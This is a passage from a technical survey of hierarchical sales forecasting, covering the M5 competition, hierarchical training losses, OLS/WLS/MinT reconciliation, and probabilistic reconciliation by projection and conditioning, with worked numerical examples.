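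The connection between them was a single number, λ, in the training loss for the items. LightGBM learns from the gradient of the loss, and Anderer changed the gradient for squared error to

- −2e when the forecast is too high (e < 0)
- −2λe when the forecast is too low (e ≥ 0)

where e is the actual value minus the forecast. With λ below 1, low forecasts cost less and the model forecasts less overall, while λ above 1 has the opposite effect. Anderer trained the item models with different values of λ, summed their forecasts, and looked for the value that brought the sums closest to the N-BEATS forecasts over the 28 days. He settled on 0.95 and averaged five models with values from 0.90 to 0.99. The final forecasts were still bottom-up sums, and he did not submit the N-BEATS forecasts themselves.

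The entry did very well at the upper levels but ranked 48th or 49th of the top 50 at the three product levels. Anderer and Li accept this trade-off, arguing that head offices often care more about totals. The alignment also must be redone for each period. When they checked the previous four weeks against actual sales, the best λ was 1.16.

A method like this depends on an accurate forecast of the total, and Ma and Fildes doubt that N-BEATS provided one. They put its error for the company total at 0.344 in the official period, compared with 0.188 for their direct bottom-up model. Yet Anderer's submission, which he had aligned with the N-BEATS forecast, scored 0.186. A likely reason is that λ shifts the overall level of the item forecasts and leaves their day-to-day pattern to LightGBM, so errors in the N-BEATS pattern had little effect. The result could also be luck, since there was only one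 test period.

### A loss that includes the aggregates

Anderer's λ can correct only one shared error, the overall level. Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale*, train a bottom-up model on the errors of every aggregate instead. A single global model forecasts only the bottom series. At each training step, the software sums those forecasts through S and compares every series with its actual value. For sums across series, the loss on a given day is

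L = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ỹᵢ)² / (2 l nᵢ)

where i runs over all series in the hierarchy, l is the number of levels, and nᵢ is the number of bottom series that make up series i. Without the division by nᵢ, the large aggregates would dominate the gradient and make training unstable.

The gradient shows how this differs from ordinary squared error. For each bottom series, it is the average over the levels of the mean error of the group that contains the series. In the one-shop example with two levels, if e_A and e_B are the forecasts minus the actual values, the gradient for item A is

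½ e_A + ½ (e_A + e_B)/2 = ¾ e_A + ¼ e_B

If both forecasts are 2 units too high, the gradient is 2, the same as for half the squared error. If A is 2 too high and B is 2 too low, the gradient is 1. Errors that cancel in the total therefore count for less than errors that add up, a distinction that item-level training ignores. Perfect item forecasts minimise both losses, so the new loss only changes which errors training reduces most strongly when the model is imperfect.

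Computing the new loss naively would be slow. For M5, S has 42,840 rows and 30,490 columns, or about 1.3 billion cells. Each bottom series belongs to one series at each of the 12 levels, so only about 366,000 cells contain a 1, and more than 99.97% are zero. Sparse matrix software stores and multiplies only the non-zero cells. On the full M5 data, training took 173 seconds with ordinary squared error, 318 seconds with the sparse version of the new loss and 1,185 seconds with the dense version. Forecasting took 11 seconds with either squared error or the sparse loss, because the model needs no further adjustment after training.

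Sprangers and colleagues compared this approach on M5 with two alternatives that forecast every level. One uses a separate LightGBM model for each of the 12 levels, and the other uses a single global model for all series. The table gives root mean squared errors in units per day, averaged over ten random seeds. The reconciliation row shows the best of five methods that adjust the forecasts afterwards so that they add up.

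| Method | Product in a store | Store | State | Company | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, squared error | 2.11 | 416 | 997 | 2,086 | 22.4 |
| Bottom-up, new loss | 2.11 | 388 | 878 | 1,819 | 19.5 |
| 12 models, unadjusted | 2.11 | 474 | 1,269 | 3,339 | 30.1 |
| 12 models, reconciled | 2.11 | 411 | 1,068 | 2,541 | 25.1 |
| One model for all levels, unadjusted | 2.16 | 458 | 1,807 | 3,273 | 32.8 |

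The new loss lowered the error by 13% for the company total and left it unchanged at the bottom level, as expected if it mainly removes errors that the series share. The gain over all series was smaller in mean absolute error, about 5%, and the Tweedie loss did about as well. To test whether the hierarchy mattered, Sprangers and colleagues trained with randomly generated groupings. The error over all series was then 5% higher than with plain squared error, so the benefit depends on using the real groups.

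The comparison with the other designs is less convincing. A boosted tree trained on the company total has only one series to learn from, and its error of 3,339 made it a poor starting point for reconciliation. The global model for all levels used past sales as inputs, apparently without scaling each series, so it may have had the scale problem described earlier. More seriously, the experiment covered only one 28-day test period. Ma and Fildes saw top-level errors more than double from one period to the next, and averaging over random seeds does not account for that variation.

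Adding weekly, monthly and yearly totals to the loss made the forecasts worse, with an error over all series 33% higher than with plain squared error. Sprangers and colleagues leave open how to combine sums across series with sums over time.

They also tested the loss on data from bol, a European online retailer that forecasts weekly demand for about 5 million products. Its existing model used the Tweedie loss. The new loss, with four levels, lowered root mean squared error by 1–2% and mean absolute error by about 10% at product level, and improved the forecasts for product groups by about 5%. But plain squared error also did well, so much of the gain may have come from dropping the Tweedie loss. For products that sold more than 100 units a week, the Tweedie loss was still better, often by up to 5%. Weekly sales that high make up only 0.4% of the retailer's records but 18% of its demand.

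Because the model forecasts only the bottom-level series, its output is coherent for any grouping, including one defined after training, but the accuracy gain applies to the groups in the loss. Sprangers and colleagues tested only point forecasts from boosted trees, which compute gradients for all products at once. A neural network usually trains on small random batches, and the error of a store's total cannot be computed from a batch that lacks some of the store's products.

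## Adjusting point forecasts so that they add up

Bottom-up and top-down forecasting discard most of the base forecasts. Reconciliation instead starts with a forecast for every series in the hierarchy and adjusts them all so that they are coherent. Linear reconciliation methods still produce forecasts of the form ỹ = S G ŷ, but G now combines base forecasts from every level. These methods differ only in how they choose G.

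Suppose the one-shop example has new base forecasts of 100 for the total T, 45 for item A and 40 for item B. The items sum to 85, which is 15 units less than the total. Closing this gap requires lowering the total forecast, raising the item forecasts, or both.

### The nearest coherent forecasts

Ordinary least squares (OLS) reconciliation picks the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts, meaning those with the smallest sum of squared changes. All three series count equally, so each moves by a third of the gap, and the result is 95 for T, 50 for A and 45 for B. Geometrically, OLS drops a perpendicular from the point (100, 45, 40) onto the plane T = A + B, which makes it an orthogonal projection. In matrix form, G = (S′S)⁻¹S′:

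```
        T     A     B
A    [ 1/3   2/3  -1/3 ]
B    [ 1/3  -1/3   2/3 ]
```

The first row combines two forecasts of A. The direct forecast is 45, and subtracting B from the total gives 100 − 40 = 60. OLS weights the first by 2/3 and the second by 1/3, which makes 50.

*Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) describes how Hyndman and colleagues introduced the method as a regression in 2011. They treated the base forecasts as noisy measurements of S β, where β holds the unknown expected values of the bottom series, and estimated β by least squares. The best weights depend on the covariance matrix of the noise, but Hyndman and colleagues had no workable estimate of it, so they assumed equal variances and no correlation.

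Treating all series equally causes problems when they differ in size. If a store's total and its 3,049 products disagree by 305 units a day, OLS moves each of the 3,050 forecasts by 0.1 units. That change is negligible for the store's total, but for a product that sells once a week it is 70% of average daily sales. Such changes may explain why the 2011 method did worse than bottom-up on 772 series of electricity use in New York State in *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* (Burba and Chen, 2021). Its average scaled error was 3.08, against 0.70 for bottom-up.

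### Weights from past errors

Let W be the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, with the error variance of each series on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The general formula is

G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹

With the identity matrix as W, this is OLS. Weighted least squares (WLS) uses a diagonal W, which gives each series its own variance and sets the covariances to zero. Suppose the variances are 9 for T and 3 for each item. WLS divides the gap among the three forecasts in proportion to their variances, so T falls by 9 and the items rise by 3 each, to give 91, 48 and 43.

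The forecast for T changes most because it is the least reliable. Its error variance is 9, while the sum of the item forecasts has an error variance of 3 + 3 = 6. The final total is a weighted average of the direct forecast, with weight 6/15, and the sum, with weight 9/15, which gives 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 85 = 91.

A forecaster who has no record of past errors can use structural scaling, which sets each series' error variance to the number of bottom-level series it contains. If T is the total of two items, its variance is 2 and each item's is 1, so T's forecast moves by half the gap between it and the sum of the item forecasts.

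Minimum trace reconciliation (MinT) uses the full matrix W, including the covariances. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) derived it in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, here the total error variance of the final forecasts. An equivalent formula shows more clearly what MinT does. Let C be a matrix with one row for each sum that must hold, in this case the single row (1 −1 −1). Then

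ỹ = ŷ − W C′ (C W C′)⁻¹ C ŷ

Here C ŷ is the gap of 15. The actual values have no gap, so the gap in the forecasts consists entirely of forecast errors. C W C′ is the gap's variance, and W C′ holds the covariance of each forecast's error with the gap. The formula therefore uses linear regression to predict each forecast's error from the gap and subtracts the prediction. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) similarly describes it as a correction of the base forecasts by a weighted combination of the coherence errors.

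Covariances can change the direction of an adjustment. An unexpected rush for item A makes the forecasts for both A and T too low, so their errors tend to have the same sign. Suppose these errors have a covariance of 3.75, a correlation of 0.72, and the variances are unchanged. The variance of the gap falls to 9 + 3 + 3 − 2 × 3.75 = 7.5. The covariances with the gap are 5.25 for T, 0.75 for A and −3 for B. Multiplying them by 15/7.5 gives corrections that lower T by 10.5 and A by 1.5 and raise B by 6. A falls even though the item forecasts sum to less than the forecast for the total. A positive gap suggests that the forecast for T is too high, and when it is, the forecast for A usually is too.

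| Method | What it assumes about the errors | T | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | equal variances, no correlation | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| Structural scaling | variance proportional to number of bottom series | 92.5 | 48.75 | 43.75 |
| WLS | variances 9, 3, 3, no correlation | 91 | 48 | 43 |
| MinT | variances 9, 3, 3, covariance of T and A 3.75 | 89.5 | 43.5 | 46 |

All of these methods satisfy G S = I, the condition that keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased. This condition also leaves forecasts that already add up unchanged, because S G (S b) = S b, so S G is a projection onto the set of coherent vectors. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) proves that, conversely, a linear adjustment that yields coherent forecasts preserves unbiasedness only if it is such a projection. The OLS projection is orthogonal, and the others are usually oblique.

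### What the projections guarantee

OLS reduces the total squared error by the squared length of the adjustment, here 5² + 5² + 5² = 75, whatever tomorrow's actual sales turn out to be. Those sales will lie somewhere on the plane T = A + B, and OLS moves the base forecasts perpendicularly onto that plane. The base forecasts, the final forecasts and the outcome therefore form a right triangle, and the reduction follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, trace this argument to Panagiotelis and colleagues.

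Suppose tomorrow's sales turn out to be 60 for A and 50 for B:

| | T | A | B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 110 | 60 | 50 | |
| Base forecasts | 100 | 45 | 40 | 425 |
| OLS | 95 | 50 | 45 | 350 |
| WLS | 91 | 48 | 43 | 554 |

As guaranteed, OLS lowers the total squared error, here by 75, but it makes the forecast for T worse. WLS increases the total squared error. Its similar guarantee applies only when each squared error is divided by that series' variance. This weighted total falls from 119.4 to 104.4, but few planners have costs that are proportional to it.

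If the base forecasts are unbiased and W is the true covariance matrix, no linear method that preserves unbiasedness has a lower expected total squared error than MinT. Wickramasuriya proves that, under these assumptions, the expected squared error of each series is also no higher than with OLS or with the base forecasts. For example, if the errors for a total and its two components are independent with variances of 9, 3 and 3, MinT reduces the variances to 3.6, 2.4 and 2.4.

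OLS does not guarantee this for each series. In the same case, it reduces the variance to 4.67 for the total and 2.67 for each item. But if the item forecasts had variances of 1 instead of 3, OLS would raise those variances to 1.56, because it would combine good item forecasts with a poor forecast of the total.

When W is known, MinT gives the same reconciled forecasts whichever series the forecaster weights most heavily, so putting ten times the weight on errors in the total would not change G. Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2025) discuss this property in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*. The weights matter only when W is estimated or the forecasts are biased.

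In practice both are usually true. Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* that MinT may worsen forecasts at some levels. This is compatible with Wickramasuriya's proof, which assumes that the true W is known, whereas in practice it has to be estimated.

### Biased base forecasts

A neural network trained on absolute error forecasts medians, which for skewed sales lie below the mean. Suppose expected sales are 100 for T, 52 for A and 48 for B, and the network correctly forecasts 100 for T but only 45 for A and 40 for B. The gap of 15 between the total and the sum of the items is entirely bias. WLS with variances of 9, 3 and 3 treats it as noise and lowers the total to 91, which is 9 units too low.

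The result depends on how the forecaster computes W. A common estimate averages the squares and products of past errors without first subtracting the mean error, so bias makes a forecast look less reliable. The diagonal entry for A becomes 3 + 7² = 52, and the one for B becomes 3 + 8² = 67. WLS then gives about 98.9, 51.1 and 47.9, close to the true values. This works here only because the forecast of the total is unbiased.

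The direct remedy for bias is to subtract each series' average past error from its forecasts before reconciling them. Panagiotelis and colleagues propose this correction in *Forecast reconciliation* (2021). On Australian tourism data, correcting and then reconciling the forecasts did better than either step alone. The correction assumes that the bias will persist. For a neural network, the average has to come from data outside the training set, where the errors are representative.

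### Estimating the covariance matrix

Forecasters usually estimate W from the training residuals, the differences between the model's one-step-ahead predictions and the training data. *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (2024) argues that this favours over-parameterised models, which fit the training data closely but predict new data poorly.

Multiplying W by a constant leaves G unchanged, so it doesn't matter if the residuals are too small by the same factor for every series. The problem arises when a model overfits some series more than others. If a network has nearly memorised the history of the total, its residual variance for T might be 1.5 when the variance on new data is 9. If the variance for each item is 3, WLS then moves T by only 3 units and each item by 6, to give 97, 51 and 46, so the least reliable forecast is adjusted the least.

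Held-out errors avoid this problem. Abolghasemi, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Balancing Accuracy and Costs in Cross-Temporal Hierarchies*, estimate W for wind farms from errors on a validation period not used to train the forecasting models. They can spare a long validation period because their data arrive every ten minutes, but a company with three years of monthly sales cannot. A global network has to be trained only once to produce these errors, because it can forecast from many successive dates in the validation period without refitting. If the forecaster then retrains the network on all the data, W still describes the errors of the earlier version.

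Most software estimates the error covariance matrix W for one step ahead and assumes that the matrix for h steps ahead is a multiple of it. The multiple cancels in the formula for G, so G is the same at every horizon. The assumption is wrong if errors in the total grow faster with the horizon than errors in the items, as they may when a trend changes.

Then there is the sheer number of entries. The 555 series of the larger tourism dataset have 154,290 different variances and covariances, and the data cover only 228 months. With fewer observations than series, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. Shrinkage solves this by pulling the covariances towards zero and leaving the variances alone:

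W = λ diag(Ŵ) + (1 − λ) Ŵ

where Ŵ is the sample covariance matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2020) give the usual choice of λ in *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning*. It is the sum of the estimated sampling variances of all the correlations, divided by the sum of the squared correlations. Noisy correlations therefore lead to more shrinkage. In the MinT example, λ = 0.5 halves the covariance between T and A, and the forecasts become 90.5, 46.5 and 44. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, recommend shrinkage for large hierarchies and short samples.

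A simulation by Wickramasuriya shows how much the accuracy of the adjusted forecasts depends on the estimate. It used 43 series with positively correlated errors, 100 training observations and 1,000 repetitions. The table gives the change in mean squared error across all series, relative to the base forecasts.

| Method | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | −18.0% | −4.3% |
| WLS | −48.9% | −14.0% |
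| MinT, sample covariances | −60.6% | −15.1% |
| MinT, shrunk covariances | −55.7% | −17.3% |

Most of MinT's apparent gain came from fitting the training errors. Shrinkage fit those errors less closely and did better on new data, but it still raised the error at the middle level of the hierarchy by 0.9%. The base forecasts came from small statistical models, and the gap between the two columns could be wider for a large network.

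The weights can also change over time. *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* (2026) predicts the errors of the bottom series by ridge regression and updates the coefficients as new errors arrive. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and when they are all zero, the method simply sums the unadjusted bottom forecasts. With little data, the method therefore stays close to bottom-up, whereas strong shrinkage of W leads to WLS.

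### Errors that the series share

A global model's errors tend to be correlated across series, and a diagonal W leaves out these correlations. In the earlier example of a store with 3,049 products, a correlation of 0.01 between product errors gave their sum an error standard deviation of about 310 units. Suppose a direct forecast of the store total has an error standard deviation of 100 units, and its errors are unrelated to those of the products.

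The best combination gives the sum a weight of about 9%. WLS gives it 77% because it assumes independent errors, which would give the sum an error standard deviation of 55 units. The reconciled store forecast then has an error standard deviation of about 239 units, more than twice that of the direct forecast.

Shrinkage helps less than one might hope. With 400 days of errors, each estimated correlation has a sampling error of about 0.05, five times the true value. The formula for λ gives about 0.96, which removes nearly all of the correlation, and the sum still gets a weight of about 60%. But the forecaster can measure the variance of the sum quite well from the same 400 days, by adding up the product errors for each day and taking the variance of those totals. Comparing it with the variance that W implies is a quick check before reconciling.

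Reconciliation can correct only errors that are related to a disagreement between levels. If a network misses a heat wave and forecasts A, B and T all 20% too low, the forecasts may still add up, and then every projection leaves them unchanged. In the constraint formula, any part of W of the form S Ω S′ cancels because C S = 0. Wickramasuriya uses this fact to prove that MinT and the 2011 regression with its ideal weights are the same method.

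### Regression without the unbiasedness condition

Ben Taieb and Koo proposed in 2019 to drop the condition G S = I and choose G by its results on held-out data. Let each row of Ŷ hold the base forecasts of all series for one past period, and each row of B the actual values of the bottom series. The method regresses the actual values on the forecasts:

G = B′Ŷ (Ŷ′Ŷ)⁻¹

If the base forecasts are always 10% too low at every level, this G can scale them all up, which a projection can't do because it must leave coherent forecasts unchanged. Wickramasuriya proves that, using the true averages instead of the sample ones, this method has an expected squared error no higher than MinT's for every series.

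The method has many coefficients to estimate. For the larger tourism dataset, G has 304 rows and 555 columns, which makes 168,720 coefficients, and Ŷ′Ŷ has no inverse unless the held-out data cover at least 555 periods. Ben Taieb and Koo therefore add regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The method also assumes that the relation between forecasts and outcomes is stable, so its adjustments would be wrong if a bias changed sign after a price increase.

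Wickramasuriya's simulation included a version without regularisation that used training predictions in place of held-out forecasts. In the setting of the table above, it reduced the error by 87.5% on the training data but raised it by 9.2% on new data. When some error correlations were positive and others negative, however, it reduced the error on new data by 36.7%, slightly more than MinT. Dropping the unbiasedness condition can therefore improve accuracy, but it is unlikely to help when the history is short and the network is overfitted.

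Tsiourvas, Sun and colleagues (2024) stay closer to MinT in *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series*. They learn the direction of the projection from data instead of computing it from an estimated W. Because the method is still a projection, it relies on roughly unbiased base forecasts.

### Outliers and uncertain weights

Ordinary least squares (OLS) spreads a large error in one forecast across the hierarchy. Suppose the network forecasts 145 for item A instead of 45. The item forecasts now add up to 85 units more than the forecast total, so OLS lowers each item forecast by 28.3 and raises the total by the same amount. Item B's reasonable forecast of 40 drops to 11.7.

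Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, replace the squared changes with another loss, such as the absolute change or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small changes and linear for large ones. Absolute changes tend to concentrate the correction on a few series. In the original example, with variances of 9, 3 and 3, the whole 15 units would come off the total, because the method divides each change by the standard deviation of that series' errors, which is largest for the total.

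With only one sum to satisfy, no method can identify whether T or A is wrong. A grouped hierarchy provides more evidence. If the forecast for item A in shop 1 is 100 units too high, it conflicts with the forecasts for item A, for shop 1 and for the grand total. Lowering that one forecast by 100 units resolves all three conflicts, while keeping it would require changing the other three by 100 each. Minimizing absolute loss with equal weights therefore changes only the faulty forecast. This approach assumes that most forecasts are good and a few are bad, so it does not protect against a bias shared by thousands of products. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, absolute loss with equal weights did well at medium and long horizons and was sometimes the best method. Using equal weights would also remove the need to estimate W.

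Aikawa and colleagues address errors in W itself. They set lower and upper bounds for each entry of the inverse of W, and choose the G that gives the smallest weighted squared error on past data under the worst matrix within those bounds. They don't require G S = I. They report better forecasts than existing methods on five datasets. Narrow bounds may exclude the true matrix, but widening them makes the method guard against cases that never arise. The method also requires semidefinite optimisation, which Wang and colleagues consider computationally demanding.

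### Keeping forecasts above zero

A projection can turn a small positive forecast into a negative one. In *Optimal Non-negative Forecast Reconciliation*, Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2022) call this a serious issue for data such as sales and tourist numbers. Negative forecasts are almost unavoidable for slow-moving products. If the forecasts for 3,049 products add up to 305 units more than the store forecast, OLS subtracts 0.1 from each, and any product forecast below 0.1 units a day becomes negative.

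Replacing the negative values with zero breaks coherence again, so the non-negativity constraint has to be part of the optimisation. Take base forecasts of 70 for T, 83 for A and 2 for B. OLS gives 75, 78 and −3. If no forecast may be negative, the closest coherent set is 76.5, 76.5 and 0. A fixed matrix G no longer gives the solution, so the software has to solve a quadratic programme (least squares with inequality constraints) for each set of forecasts.

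OLS reconciliation still never moves forecasts further from actual sales when negative values are ruled out. Coherent, non-negative forecasts form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Actual sales always lie in this set, and moving a forecast to the set's nearest point never increases its distance to any point in the set. However, the adjusted forecasts are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because where the correct forecast is zero, errors can only be upwards, which makes the forecast too high on average.

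A planner can also fix some forecasts in advance, such as a total that head office has already approved. The package described by Girolimetto and colleagues supports this. In the original example, holding T at 100 and using OLS for the rest gives 52.5 for A and 47.5 for B. This amounts to setting the error variance of T to zero, and any error in the approved total carries over into the item forecasts.

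### Learned reconcilers

The best combination of base forecasts may depend on the situation. For example, a store forecast might be more useful for predicting ice cream sales in summer than in winter. A non-linear function can account for this, unlike a fixed matrix G.

Spiliotis and colleagues train one tree-based model, either a random forest or boosted trees, for each bottom series. To get training data, they fit the base forecasting models to the first part of the history, forecast one step ahead, add the next observation and repeat. Each forecast is therefore for an observation that the base models had not been fitted to. Each tree model takes the base forecasts of all series for a period as inputs and learns to predict the actual value of its own bottom series. The final forecasts for the higher levels are sums of these predictions.

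The procedure doesn't need W or unbiased base forecasts, but it needs a long run of past forecasts and assumes that their relation to the outcomes will persist. Forests can't predict beyond the range of their training targets, so their forecasts will be too low for a product whose sales grow past that range. On M5 the method would require 30,490 separate models, which loses the advantage of fitting one global model to all the series. Each model minimises only the error of its own series, so errors can still accumulate in the total.

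Burba and Chen use a single neural network instead. An encoder turns the base forecasts of all series into forecasts for the bottom series, and a fixed decoder multiplies them by S. The loss can cover every level and use any error measure, though absolute error brings back the conflict between medians and sums. They initialise the weights so that the untrained network reproduces the bottom-up forecasts, and training then changes these where the data support it. For hierarchies with many series and little history, they let each output depend only on its own series and that series' ancestors. This reduces the number of weights but prevents the network from using sibling series.

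Burba and Chen tested the method on four datasets, but used a global model for the base forecasts only on the electricity data. There the method's scaled error was 0.7038, compared with 0.7041 for plain bottom-up. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. With 36 training periods for 772 series, there was little data to move the network from its starting point. Burba and Chen also suggest training the reconciler and a neural forecaster together, so that the forecaster learns from errors in the reconciled forecasts.

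## Making predictive distributions add up

To decide how much spare stock to hold, a shop needs more than a point forecast of 91 units. It needs a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible level of sales. A joint predictive distribution covers all the series in a hierarchy, and each draw from it is one possible future with a value for every series. The distribution has probabilistic coherence if the values in every draw add up across the hierarchy. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues, 2020) defines this through the bottom series. Any set of bottom-level outcomes must have the same probability as the set of full vectors that S produces from it, so vectors that don't add up have probability zero.

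### The missing dependence

Most global models output a separate distribution for each series, known as its marginal distribution. Suppose tomorrow's sales are normally distributed, with mean 60 and standard deviation 12 for item A, and mean 50 and standard deviation 16 for item B. The total has mean 110, but its variance is 12² + 16² + 2ρ × 12 × 16, where ρ is the correlation between the two items.

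| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | 95% quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 142.9 |
| 0.8 | 26.6 | 153.7 |

To cover total demand on 95% of days, the shop needs 143 units in one case and 154 in the other, even though each item's forecast is the same in both.

A direct forecast of the total gives some information about how the series depend on each other. If all three distributions are normal, with standard deviations of 12 and 16 for the two series and 20 for the total, the correlation must be 0. But the 3,049 products in a Walmart store have about 4.6 million pairwise correlations, and the spread of one store total fixes only a weighted average of them. Separate forecasts can also be incompatible. If the direct forecast for the total had a standard deviation of 30, no coherent distribution could have these three marginals, because the total's standard deviation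 can't exceed 12 + 16 = 28.

### Normal distributions

If the base forecasts have a joint normal distribution with mean ŷ and covariance matrix W, any linear adjustment S G gives another normal distribution, with mean S G ŷ and covariance S G W G′ S′. In the earlier example with independent errors, WLS moved the forecasts for T, A and B from 100, 45 and 40 to 91, 48 and 43 and cut their variances from 9, 3 and 3 to 3.6, 2.4 and 2.4. WLS also creates a covariance of −0.6 between A and B, because the forecast of T limits their sum, so higher values of A tend to come with lower values of B. The variance of A + B is therefore 2.4 + 2.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 3.6, the same as the variance of T.

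The 90% interval for the total narrows from 100 ± 4.9 to 91 ± 3.1, but this narrowing depends on the variances in W being right. They imply a gap between the base forecasts with a standard deviation of only 3.9. The actual gap was 15, nearly four times as large, which suggests that W is too small. The covariance formula does not include the gap, so the intervals shrink by the same amount however much the forecasts disagree. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) drops the assumption that W is known.

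### Projecting each draw

Forecasts that are not normal rarely have a closed form, but many models can simulate them. Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that if you draw from the joint base distribution and reconcile each draw as if it were a point forecast, the results are draws from the reconciled distribution. With the WLS weights above, T absorbs 60% of each gap and the items 20% each:

| Draw | T | A | B | Gap | T after | A after | B after |
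|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 47 | 45 | 5 | 94 | 48 | 46 |
| 2 | 106 | 46 | 40 | 20 | 94 | 50 | 44 |

The draws have to be joint, with T, A and B coming from the same simulated future. If the true correlation between items A and B is 0.8 but the software simulates them independently and sums them, every draw adds up, but the total's distribution is too narrow, with a standard deviation of 20.

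Panagiotelis and colleagues tested several adjustments on simulated data with seven series, four of them at the bottom level. They scored the results with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to vectors. MinT with shrunk covariances did best when they drew the base forecasts jointly. When they drew each series independently, the best method learned G and a constant shift by gradient descent on the energy score. Both methods beat the unadjusted forecasts significantly, as did OLS. Girolimetto and colleagues leave the learned method out of their software because regression-based methods typically outperform it and need less computation.

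The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, is unsuitable for comparing coherent forecasts with incoherent ones. Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that an incoherent forecast can get a better log score than the true distribution. All outcomes lie on the plane T = A + B, so concentrating a forecast's probability in an ever thinner slab around the plane raises its density there without limit.

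### Conditioning on the sums

Conditioning keeps only the futures in which the items and the total agree, and reweights them. Biswas, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, describe it as slicing the joint distribution along the coherent set. The version in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, by Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu (2022), has four steps:

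1. Combine the forecasts of the bottom series into a joint distribution.
2. Work out the total for each combination of bottom values.
3. Multiply the probability of each combination by the probability that the direct forecast gives to its total.
4. Divide by the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the smallest example, two bottom-level quantities are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The direct forecast of their total assigns probability 0.5 to 0, 0.2 to 1 and 0.3 to 2.

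| A | B | Total | Bottom forecasts | Direct forecast | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.250 |

For normal distributions, conditioning gives the same answer as projecting with the matching W. *Reconciling Hierarchical Forecasts via Bayes' Rule* (2019) derives the reconciled forecasts by conditioning, treating the bottom-level forecasts as prior knowledge and the aggregate forecasts as noisy measurements of sums of the bottom-level series. For other distributions, the two methods give different answers.

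Step 3 assumes that the direct forecast is independent evidence, which is not the case when a global model forecasts the items and the total from overlapping histories. If the chance of a sale in the example is lowered from 0.5 to 0.4 for each item and the direct forecast stays the same, the base means agree, since both sources give a mean total of 0.8. Projection would leave these means unchanged. Conditioning lowers the mean of each item to 0.30 and the mean of the total to 0.59, because both sources lean towards zero and multiplying them strengthens that lean. *Properties of the reconciled distributions for Gaussian and count forecasts* (2023) analyses this pull towards zero in skewed low counts. The pull is correct if the sources are independent, but if both rely on the same quiet month, conditioning counts that month twice.

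Listing every combination is impossible in a large hierarchy. Corani and colleagues used a general-purpose sampler, which took two to three minutes for one hierarchy with 12 bottom values and 16 aggregates. *Efficient probabilistic reconciliation of forecasts for real-valued and count time series* (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2022) proposed a faster method, bottom-up importance sampling (BUIS). It draws bottom values from their forecasts, adds them up, weights each draw by the probability that the direct forecast gives to its total, and resamples in proportion to the weights. In an example with normal forecasts and base means of 9, 2 and 4, the R package documentation on CRAN reports reconciled means of 7.41, 2.71 and 4.71 from both BUIS and the exact formula. The method becomes unreliable when the bottom forecasts rarely produce totals near the direct forecast, because a few draws then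 carry nearly all the weight.

### Counts and zeros

Projection does not preserve whole numbers. If a draw has no sales of A, one sale of B and a total of 0, OLS turns it into −0.33, 0.67 and 0.33. If the forecast for a slow-moving product gave a 70% chance of zero sales, projection replaces those zeros with small positive and negative fractions. Biswas and colleagues note that a mapping method designed for counts exists but does not scale to large problems, and that nobody has applied projection to hierarchies that mix counts with continuous series. Conditioning works for both counts and mixed hierarchies because it only reweights outcomes that are already possible under the bottom forecasts. Summing joint draws of the bottom counts also preserves whole numbers and zeros, but it does not use the direct forecasts of the aggregates.

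Corani and colleagues compared conditioning with normal reconciliation on sums over time, from months up to years. They measured improvement as a share of the average of the two methods' scores. For 219 series of car-part sales, 94% of them intermittent, conditioning improved the energy score by 27% and the ranked probability score, the equivalent of the CRPS for counts, by 51%. For 135 series of hospital patient numbers, which were high enough to look normally distributed, the two methods scored practically the same. Some of the gain on car parts must come from using a count distribution, but conditioning also beat the unadjusted count forecasts by 34% on the energy score. The prediction intervals were sometimes too short, which Corani and colleagues hope to fix by modelling the correlation between base forecasts.

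Cutting off the negative part of each month's normal distribution before summing gave worse forecasts than leaving the negative values in. Scaled absolute error was 2% higher for single months and 30% higher for the year, because the cut raises every month's mean and the twelve small increases add up in the annual total.

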